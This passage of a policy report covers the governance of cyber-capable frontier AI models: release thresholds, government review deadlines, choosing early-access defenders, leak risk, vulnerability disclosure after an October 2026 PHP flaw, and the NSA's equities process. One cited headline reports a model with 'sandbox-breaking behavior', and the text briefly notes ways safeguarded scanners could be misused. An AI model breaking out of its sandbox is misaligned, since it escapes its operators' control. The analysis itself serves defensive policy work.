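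A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outsider can check the figure against the hardware. But compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls it a screen, not a definition of risk. A company can design a training run to stay just below a compute threshold, and further training that uses little compute can add dangerous abilities afterwards. Thresholds also become outdated. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the American laws would no longer cover it.

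A capability trigger is closer to what people fear, but a developer can't be sure whether its model meets the trigger until someone tests the model. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets are defended. For example, the same model is more dangerous when most hospitals haven't installed security patches.

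The two triggers work better in sequence. A low compute threshold could determine which models a tester must examine, and the capability test could then determine the category. De Mooy would add checks for major changes after training, the form of release (including open weights) and how widely people use the model. These would help cover models below the compute threshold. She also argues that reviewers should examine whole systems of cooperating agents, because a group of models with the right tools may be able to do things that none of them can do alone.

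Whether to keep the criteria secret is a separate choice. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the order's classified benchmarking with the European Union's public criteria. De Mooy's comparison with export controls suggests a way to combine the two approaches. For decades the American government has published limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies can therefore tell whether they need a licence without foreign governments learning how the analysts work.

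The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can look up the length of a key but not a model's ability to break into a power company. A public threshold for AI would have to be described in words, which leaves room for dispute. But OpenAI has published a two-sentence description of its Critical level, and it seems unlikely to help an attacker. The NSA could publish something similar and keep its test problems secret. Developers could then build their own tests and predict the result reasonably well.

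### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable. Her concern is that officials will run it at their own discretion, and she proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer:

1. **What makes a model covered?** The government should publish the types of capability that count, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA's director reaches a finding.
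2. **How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?** It should have a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.
3. **Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?**
4. **What can a developer do about a wrong decision?** It should receive the evidence and reasoning in writing, with only narrow security redactions, along with a way out of the restriction and an appeal to a different government authority.
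5. **What will the public learn, and when?** The government should publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. It should announce any restriction promptly.

The review could end in only five ways: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Each would need written reasons tied to published standards.

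A closed list makes it harder for officials to invent a special punishment for one company. An official could not, for example, informally ask for free computing power in exchange for approval, unless "conditions" were vague enough to include it. The list would be stronger if it also defined the permitted conditions and treated open weights separately, since "proceed" means something very different when the developer can't recall the model.

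Written reasons are easy to provide and would have resolved many of the questions that remain about the Anthropic and GPT-5.6 cases. An appeal is harder to arrange, because the courts are too slow for a 30-day review. Another agency could hear the appeal quickly, but because the president is in charge of both agencies, it would be better at correcting honest mistakes than political ones.

### A dangerous model on day 30

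De Mooy's most contentious demand is release by default, which lets a developer launch a model unless officials openly act to stop it. Without this rule, an agency can block a model indefinitely by failing to answer, and never has to defend a decision.

But suppose day 30 arrives and the model in the worked example still has a 53% chance of being dangerous, and could do 10 times as much harm as delaying it would. Automatic release would be a serious mistake. De Mooy would let the government continue the restriction under a defined legal power, but Congress hasn't created one for this purpose. Officials would have to either allow the release or stretch export control law, which was written for something else and fits this case poorly.

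A bounded delay helps only if new evidence could change the decision. Suppose a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. If it also flags the model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 53% to 84%. If it clears the model, the chance falls to 12%. When the harm from a dangerous release is 1.5 times the loss from restriction, a second flag justifies restricting the model and a clear result justifies releasing it, so the extra test could be worth the wait. When the harm is 10 times the loss, restriction is justified even if the second test clears the model. Officials should then restrict the model at once and explain why, since waiting for this one test would not change the decision.

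The default could also depend on how easily the developer can reverse the release. If officials miss the deadline, the developer could offer a model that selected partners already have as a restricted public service, with monitoring and a duty to withdraw it if someone finds a serious bypass. A missed deadline should never allow the developer to release open weights. Even a restricted release would expose the public to some danger if the safeguards were weak, so officials would need a narrow, temporary power to stop it. They should be able to extend the stop only once, for a fixed period and with a signed explanation.

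The start of the 30-day period matters almost as much as its length, but De Mooy notes that the order doesn't define when it starts. If it began when a developer announced its plans, a company could hand over the model in the fourth week and wait for the deadline to pass. The period should start when the testers have the access they need, and stop if the developer takes that access away or substantially changes the model. Government delays shouldn't stop it, however. If a model has been ready for testing for a month and nobody has started, the developer shouldn't have to wait because the agency is short of staff.

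## Choosing who gets early access

Giving a model to selected defenders first allows time for repairs. The benefit depends on how long the head start lasts and who gets early access.

### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic picked the first 50 or so partners in Project Glasswing itself. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries and said that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting by potential harm is a sensible way to choose the first few hundred partners, but it favours large software makers, and the estimates are Anthropic's own.

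By October Anthropic had a formal application process, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An organisation applies once, and Anthropic places it in the highest tier it qualifies for: Defense Access, Red Team Access (red teams attack systems with the owner's permission) or Specialized Access. Eligibility depends on the organisation's work, the laws it operates under, and the risk that someone could divert the model or force the organisation to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. It seems to have made at least one large exception, for the NSA. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations.

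Applicants prove who they are, describe their security work and declare that they have the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. For Specialized Access, it reviews every new organisation in collaboration with the US government.

An approved organisation may use the model on its own code, products and infrastructure. It needs separate approval to run the model for customers. Those customers may then receive a report or repaired code, but may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

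By default, Anthropic keeps records of what participants do so that it can detect misuse. This is reasonable, but the records may describe unrepaired flaws, so some defenders will hesitate to create such records. The Indian Express reports that CERT-In, India's national cyber response agency, has limited its Mythos experiments to small datasets because it doesn't want to expose sensitive information on servers it can't control. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in their own cloud storage.

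Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, and its published rules don't mention an appeal.

Wider release has come mostly through tools that don't give users direct access to the model. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos to scan their code for flaws and get suggested repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They can't use the scanner to ask for an exploit. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that customers can use the November model in the same way, even if they are outside the verification programme.

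OpenAI has a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders special versions of its models. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI companies, OpenAI trained one version, GPT-5.4 Cyber, to have extra hacking skill and fewer restrictions, while another, GPT-5.5 Cyber, announced three weeks later, was mainly more permissive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some security researchers have been unsure what kind of access AI companies were giving them.

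Much less is known about the trusted partners under Executive Order 14409, whom developers and the government choose together. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the government would not publish the list, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. De Mooy wrote in Tech Policy Press the same week that roughly 100 organisations had access, and complained that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

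Her figure is about half the size of Project Glasswing in June. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations after the June shutdown, which may explain the difference. No newer total seems to be public. Anthropic has since published its eligibility factors, so De Mooy's complaint now applies mainly to the government's list and to whatever standards officials use to review applicants for Specialized Access.

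### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies the value of a head start using a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first, deciding how many weeks the defender will have its new AI model before the attacker does. It can choose zero weeks, which is a public release, or withhold the model from both sides for the whole game. The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds, each attempting one step per round.

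The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Skipping the test is risky because a bad patch can break the system it was meant to protect. Each attempt at finding, writing or testing succeeds with a probability that depends on which AI model that side has. Once the attacker has a working exploit, it can do damage each week in proportion to the share of users who haven't installed the patch. The attacker can also wait for the patch and compare the old and new versions of the software, which often reveals the flaw.

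Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards for every possible head start, working out each side's best move in the last week, then in the week before, and so on to the start. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week it delays public release. In equilibrium, the laboratory chooses the head start with the highest payoff.

A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. An attacker using Mythos Preview has an estimated 31% chance per week of finding the flaw, and then a 26% chance per week of finishing the exploit. The average total is therefore 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The table applies the same calculation to both sides, using the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. It covers a single flaw and leaves out the attacker's option of studying the patch.

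| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's average time to an exploit | Defender's average time to ship a patch | Who finishes first on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving the new model to everyone speeds up both sides but roughly doubles the attacker's lead, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead.

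Nobody can measure these weekly probabilities directly, so Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulate a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read the same benchmark results and estimated the probabilities for five AI models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. For each of the four upgrades from one model to the next, the researchers drew 150 sets of probabilities, with a spread based on how much the experts disagreed. Early release to the defender was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, and the share was highest for Mythos Preview. In the version with two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with a public release.

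This supports the general idea of a head start fairly well, because the result depends mainly on patching having more steps than attacking, which is true whatever the exact probabilities are. The percentages are less reliable, because the five simulated experts were one AI model reading the same evidence. They probably share mistakes, so their disagreement likely understates the real uncertainty. A figure of 95% therefore doesn't mean that Project Glasswing had a 95% chance of being the right policy.

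Landolt and colleagues also assumed the cost of delay, because no public figures exist. They chose a value for which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum, and they accept that 24 weeks is not a precise recommendation. They also note that a real laboratory may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society, because the laboratory bears the cost of the delay.

The model has only one defender, so it can't be used to choose between partners. That defender can see how far the attacker has got, never leaks the AI model, and faces no attacker with a similar model from another company. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, which attackers can download freely, trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. In the table, a defender with Mythos Preview takes about 10 weeks to ship a patch, and users take another nine to install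 it. A four-month head start would therefore end about two weeks before everyone was protected against an average flaw. Open-source maintainers with a long backlog would need even longer.

### The risk of a leak

Each additional partner gives outsiders another possible route to the model. The figures below are invented and assume that the partners' risks are independent.

| Partners | Monthly risk of a leak from each | Chance of at least one leak in a month | Chance in six months |
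|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 45% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 99.8% |

A list of 1,000 careful partners is about as risky as a list of 100 partners who are ten times as careless. A developer that wants to admit more organisations can therefore offset the added risk with stricter security rules. On the same figures, a programme of 100 good partners has almost an even chance of a leak within six months, so the developer should plan for one.

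In practice, partners' risks of a leak aren't independent, because many partners use the same cloud companies and contractors. Leaks also differ in how much harm they do. Partners use these models on servers run by Anthropic or a cloud provider, so an intruder who takes over a partner's account loses access to the model when Anthropic closes the account. A thief who copied the weights could keep using the model indefinitely.

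Mythos Preview reportedly leaked on the day Project Glasswing began. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorised users reached the model through an outside contractor's access. If the contractor was working for Anthropic, as the essay suggests, a shorter list of partners would not have prevented the leak. Security at the leading AI companies could probably stop criminal gangs but not a well-equipped state, according to the essay. A developer with no partners would therefore still face some risk of a leak.

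Each additional partner adds slightly less risk than the one before, because someone else may already have leaked the model. If each partner has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given month, the 101st adds about 0.09 percentage points to the monthly risk, and the 1,001st adds less than 0.04. This assumes that a second leak does no further harm, which is only roughly true. Still, a developer with 1,000 partners has a weak case for refusing a small but well-secured company on grounds of secrecy alone.

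### Who is left out

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, so a list of 200 leaves out nearly all of them.

Small utilities and hospitals may find the entry rules hard to meet. Even for Defense Access, the tier open to individuals, Anthropic set a 15 December deadline for phishing-resistant logins. But direct access might not help a small water company much, because it mostly runs software it didn't write and can't repair. It would gain more if the makers of that software had the model. Denying the company early access is therefore less unfair than it looks, as long as somebody checks that the maker of its pump controllers has access.

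Open-source maintainers are in nearly the opposite position. They can repair their own code, and millions of people may depend on it, but many are unpaid. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access and need a paid plan. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. The credits help by covering the use of Claude, but they don't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking its suggestions.

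De Mooy worries that independent researchers and smaller companies will never have the standing to negotiate for access. A start-up could also lose customers to a rival that happened to be an early partner. In August Anthropic was already working with established security companies to build Mythos into their products, but in October it was not yet reviewing applications for such products through its public programme. Anthropic sells its own security scanner, so it may also be choosing among its competitors.

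In a paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, four employees of the American telecoms company Comcast argue that AI developers should not decide alone who gets early access. No single company knows all the equipment that power, finance and communications firms use, so a private list may miss a whole sector. Rejected firms also have to guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. Both points are sound, though Comcast presumably wants access itself.

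The Aspen Digital paper lists five questions that a public framework should answer. Anthropic's programme answers some of them:

1. **Who is eligible?** Anthropic has published the factors it considers, but not how much weight each one has.
2. **What must participants do?** They must meet security rules and keep to permitted uses. The paper would also have them promptly share what they learn.
3. **In what order does access widen?** Anthropic has announced each expansion as it came, which makes it hard for applicants to plan.
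4. **Who coordinates the participants?** Anthropic does. The paper suggests existing industry councils or meetings led by NIST.
5. **Who defines the rules?** Anthropic does, and it consults the US government about the top tier.

The government has not publicly answered any of the five for its own trusted partners.

Allied countries also worry that Washington can cut them off. The June expansion of Project Glasswing included organisations in Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and other friendly states, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Mythos 5. RUSI's commentary argues that "trusted partner" can be a political label used in place of a technical one. It predicts that such episodes will push European governments towards building their own models and poorer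 countries towards open Chinese ones.

Some foreign organisations, including CERT-In, have since gained access. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a software company in Jaipur says it joined in November. Earlier in the year Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade body, had reportedly complained to Anthropic that Indian firms maintain code used around the world. That argument should persuade American officials too, because a flaw in a controller made in Germany or India is just as dangerous in a power station in Ohio.

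The usual safety argument for a short list was strong in April, when Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted and attackers had no comparable tool. It is weaker now that a customer can receive a patch without being able to direct the model. The scanning tools carry some risk, since an attacker could submit a copy of somebody else's open-source code and read the list of flaws. That risk calls for checks on what customers scan, but it doesn't justify limiting the tools to a few hundred organisations. A short list still makes sense for the model with its safeguards reduced.

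### Developer, government or a third body

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three options for who assigns AI systems to access tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody independent checks them. Regulators have more authority but are slow and tend to use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, though they offer little evidence that one would do better. Their main examples of such a body are national AI safety institutes, which are usually government offices and so would give little protection against government capture.

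The same three candidates could choose who gets early access, and each is suited to a different part of the work. A developer can check an applicant's identity, watch for misuse and close an account within minutes, but it also has an obvious reason to favour large customers. Officials may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service, and CISA knows which hospitals and utilities most need help. But officials can also reward political friends, and an agency that uses Mythos to break into foreign systems may not want the makers of those systems to have it. A third body could be fairer to applicants that neither the developer nor the government cares about. But it would have to be more than a committee of applicants, and the industry councils that the Aspen Digital paper suggests are weak in this respect. Two of the paper's four authors have co-chaired committees of such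 a council.

A third body should probably write and publish the criteria, which the Federation of American Scientists has also called for, and hear complaints from rejected applicants. The developer would apply the criteria and run the programme day to day. CISA could nominate organisations that lack the staff to apply, and the government could object to a particular applicant within a fixed time, giving its reasons to the third body in confidence if necessary. The NSA could supply warnings but should not have a vote.

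No such body exists yet, and the head start may last only a few months, so developers will have to keep choosing who gets early access for now. They could make their choices easier to check by publishing how many applicants they accept and reject, by sector, size and country. Outsiders could then see whether small utilities or foreign firms were being excluded, and attackers would not learn the names of organisations that may hold lists of unrepaired flaws.

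## Sending discovered vulnerabilities to those who can fix them

Early access to a model helps defenders only if the flaws they find reach someone who can fix them. For decades, security researchers, software makers and distributors have mostly handled this among themselves, with governments in a supporting role. In 2026 the United States gave the Treasury a large part in it, and that October a surge in AI-discovered flaws strained the whole system.

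### From discovery to repair

One of the October flaws was in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server-side language can be identified. When a PHP process runs out of memory, it stops its current task and runs clean-up code. If it was still building a piece of data, the clean-up code may treat the unfinished data as complete. An attacker who sends the right web request can exploit this to take over the server. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it.

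A finder normally starts by reporting the flaw and showing that it is real. In this case, the Foundation had asked Calif, a Californian security firm, to examine PHP with OpenAI's tools. On 11 August, 12 days after starting, a Calif researcher found a way to exploit the flaw. A working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real, and a maintainer can spend hours checking a report that lacks one.

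OpenAI's researchers found the exploitable flaw on the same day, and the security firm Wiz later found another. Somebody then has to work out which reports describe the same flaw. The industry uses CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers to refer to flaws unambiguously. The PHP flaws became CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. Organisations can reserve a number before publishing any details.

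Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, which reflects how much damage a flaw could do and how easily. The score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, so CISA adds its own judgements to many CVE records. CISA marked a less severe PHP flaw from May as not yet exploited, open to automated attack and partial in its effects, according to a copy of the record kept by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's incident response centre. A maintainer with ten reports of similar severity could use these judgements to decide which to repair first.

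Notifying the maintainer was easy because the PHP Foundation had asked for the search. Writing the patch was much harder, and 71 days passed between the discovery and the release. The Foundation had to make major changes to the PHP engine without breaking extensions that other people had written. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

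Coordinated disclosure then depends on a short period when only the people who must prepare know about the flaw. The Foundation gave the patch to distributors, which package PHP for users, under an embargo due to end at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. The table combines the Foundation's timeline, from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with Amazon's observations, quoted in Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

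| Time in October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17th | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20th, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20th, 19:30 | The PHP project announces the patch and moves it forward by a day |
| 20th, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit |
| 21st, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several demonstration exploits |
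| 21st, 07:41 | Chainguard, a distributor, releases repaired software |
| 21st, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the patch to everyone |

Part of the leak seems to have been an honest mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a self-employed consultant posted the CVE numbers to warn other PHP users after a contact said there was no embargo. The contact had heard this from someone else. The attempt on 17 October is more worrying because Amazon doesn't know how the likely attacker got the information, which could have come from an insider or from an independent discovery.

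The Foundation criticised Chainguard because attackers could study the repaired software while most users still had no patch. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, replied that he had consulted several researchers and had released the fix to the public, not just to customers. Exploits had already been circulating for more than five hours, so the early release probably did less harm than it would have a day earlier. But it set a bad precedent, because distributors have less reason to honour an embargo if they expect a competitor to break it.

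Users still had to install the patch. At the time, 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the Foundation no longer supported, and these got no official patch. Cloudflare, which shields many websites from attacks, saw hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks within two hours of the announcement and millions by that evening. Yet ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins after about three weeks. An attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP on each server, which makes mass attacks harder. More break-ins may still come to light, but the earlier coordination made it possible to have a patch ready within a day of the public leak, and this clearly helped.

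### What Gold Eagle adds

For most AI-discovered flaws, no company like OpenAI organises the repair. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Section 2(d) of the June order called for, could help with these. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July as a joint effort by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. The Treasury houses it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Department of War has a larger role than the order suggested, since the order only told the Treasury to consult it through the NSA.

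CISA already had a system for coordinating repairs, VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs it through its CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC. Each flaw, or group of related flaws, becomes a case. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* explains that the centre asks every company involved to report its products' status as affected, unaffected or unknown. This is particularly useful when dozens of products contain the same faulty code.

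Gold Eagle takes in reports of AI-discovered flaws, checks them and removes duplicates, and those that meet CISA's normal standards then become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that traditional reports should still go straight to VINCE.

Gold Eagle also aims to send checked reports and repair advice to software makers, federal agencies and infrastructure operators. Operators can use an early warning to shield systems they can't patch, but telling more people risks a leak like the PHP one. In July an official told reporters that Gold Eagle's administrators were still working on a way to share information about flaws without leaks.

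Gold Eagle can't compel anyone to repair a flaw. Companies don't have to report flaws to it either, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CISA has some leverage. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, it can publish a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact an unresponsive maker, even if there is no patch. It can also order federal civilian agencies to install patches. On 13 October it gave them three days to repair a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software, according to SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*. But neither power helps an overworked volunteer write a patch, and publishing an unrepaired flaw endangers the maker's customers as well as embarrassing the company.

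Security specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive in August doubted that Gold Eagle would change scanning much. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, pointed out that it can prevent duplicate searches only among participants. Researchers outside it will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers. In October, for example, someone signing as "Wayne" emailed eight private encryption keys, issued by an Indian authority, directly to the major browsers' security teams. Moussouris thought Gold Eagle could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

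She also warned that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's financial crimes office took some systems offline in late November after an intruder got in. That office doesn't run Gold Eagle, but the CIA and FBI have also had recent breaches, so moving the clearinghouse to another agency wouldn't remove the danger. It would be safer to store as little as possible and delete exploit code once the maker has it.

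Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. The Linux Foundation, IBM with Red Hat, and Chainguard have all started coordination projects. Some of these may well work better than Gold Eagle, but Chainguard's early release in October is a reason not to rely on distributors alone. Stamos also suggested rebuilding CISA and giving the job back to it. This is a stronger suggestion, because researchers and software makers have worked with CISA and CERT/CC for years, while the Treasury's relationships are mainly with banks.

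It is hard to tell whether Gold Eagle has achieved anything yet, because no count of the flaws it has received, passed on or helped fix seems to be public. Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting head of vulnerability management, said on 28 October that it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, MeriTalk reported. Monthly totals would give attackers little help, and Anthropic already publishes such figures for the flaws its models find.

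The clearinghouse also has a fragile legal basis. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, before Congress extended it to 30 September. A temporary funding bill then extended it only to 11 December 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

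The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the Senate had not yet passed the bill in early November. If the law lapsed again, companies could still send reports, and contracts might replace some of the protection, but a cautious company lawyer would have good reason to advise against sending them.

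### When repair is the bottleneck

In a hypothetical example, a group of open-source maintainers receives 1,000 reports a week, of which 300 are real and distinct. They repair 200, so the backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 1,200 after 12 weeks.

Better sorting of reports can help if the maintainers have been sorting them themselves. Suppose the maintainers have a combined 1,900 hours a week, checking a report takes half an hour, and repairing a flaw takes seven hours.

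| Who checks the reports | Maintainers' hours spent checking | Repairs per week | Backlog after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers check all 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 1,200 |
| A clearinghouse removes the 700 false or duplicate reports | 150 | 250 | 600 |
| A clearinghouse does all the checking | 0 | 271 | About 340 |

The backlog would keep growing even if sorting were perfect. Repairing 300 flaws a week takes 2,100 hours, so the maintainers would need about five more full-time people. Alternatively, if AI helped cut the average repair from seven hours to six, the existing team could repair more than 300 a week and begin to catch up, as long as the patches did not create new work.

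Gazlay's answer to the flood of reports is that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". He advises agencies to concentrate on systems that face the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In the example, if 30 of the 300 new flaws each week are dangerous and the maintainers work in random order, about 120 of the 1,200 flaws waiting after 12 weeks will be dangerous, whereas none will be if the maintainers repair the dangerous ones first.

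But it is getting harder to know which flaws are safe to ignore. The PHP Foundation saw no immediate cause for concern in 2024, but the flaw became critical when AI helped researchers exploit it. Gazlay said at the same event that his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor crash bug into a way to take over a machine. His advice is right for current work, but maintainers or CISA should recheck old low-priority flaws when a much stronger model arrives. Early access to the model would let them do so before attackers can.

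Large companies can expand their repair work much more easily than volunteers can. Microsoft repaired a record 1,413 flaws in its October update, compared with 180 a year earlier and 1,273 in all of 2025, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025's annual total* (2026). Much of the burden then moves to customers' staff, who have to install the updates without breaking anything. Microsoft is trying to help by grouping flaws by the kind of system they affect.

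### The October wave and the November outages

The October increase was real, but AI's part in individual discoveries is not always clear. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*, Google's researchers found that AI had doubled the monthly rate of publicly disclosed flaws during the year. AI certainly helped find the PHP flaws, but Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* says only that it probably helped find the severe flaws that GitLab and Oracle repaired in the same week.

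Discovering more vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily lead to an equal rise in attacks. In The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, argued that AI tends to find exotic bugs that attackers struggle to use. The few confirmed PHP break-ins fit his view, although other October flaws may turn out differently.

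The NSA told website owners to install the PHP patch immediately or take their sites offline, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice. London's Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services took sites down in October as a precaution.

There is much less evidence that AI or patching caused the outages in November. Mother Jones reports that the Federal Aviation Administration traced its disruption to excessive data from routers in Texas and Arkansas, without finding the underlying cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, and both denied that their problems were cyber-related. The exception was an outage of an internal NSA communications system, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked to patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance. Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush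 to patch more generally. He may be right that it strains old systems, but no company or agency has established that it caused the other outages.

### The NSA and unrepaired flaws

The NSA's defensive and offensive jobs conflict when it learns of an unpatched flaw. Suppose a foreign ministry and an American hospital use the same model of router. If the NSA keeps a flaw in the router secret, it can use the flaw to spy on the ministry, but the hospital stays exposed to anyone else who finds it.

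The US government settles such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that discovers an unknown flaw submits it to a board of officials from ten departments and agencies:

- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
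- the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA
- the Energy Department
- the Defense Department (now the Department of War), including the NSA
- the Commerce Department
- the CIA

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do and how likely others are to find it. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, military operations or police work. It also considers relations with companies and allies. If members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws it keeps secret.

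The NSA runs the secretariat, which circulates submissions and keeps the records. The role carries no extra vote, but it is awkward for the agency that may gain most from secrecy. The charter also exempts some flaws, such as those covered by agreements with foreign governments or private companies, and a classified annex contains the details. An agency that buys a flaw under a secrecy agreement may therefore never have to submit it to the board.

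Published figures are sparse. In a summary for 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws to makers or the public through the process, including ten first submitted in earlier years, but didn't say how many it had kept. The NSA claimed in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

Reports collected under CISA's disclosure policy don't go to the VEP for a decision, so the board can't vote to hide them from the maker. This exemption probably covers Gold Eagle reports that open a VINCE case, since those belong to CISA's programme. It is less clear what happens to flaws that the government finds itself. In July an official said that Gold Eagle would use models such as Mythos to hunt for flaws, and the VEP was designed to consider flaws that the government finds.

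Even for exempt reports, the policy determines only whether the maker hears about the flaw. If the NSA saw the report, it could still use the flaw until a patch arrived. With the PHP flaws, it could have spied for more than two months without anyone voting to delay the repair.

AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because other people are more likely to find them. As a hypothetical example, if outsiders' chance of finding a particular flaw rose from 1% to 10% a month, their chance of finding it within a year would rise from about 11% to about 72%. Two teams found the same PHP flaw on the same day, and stronger models will probably make such coincidences more common. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process should reconsider secret flaws much more often than once a year.

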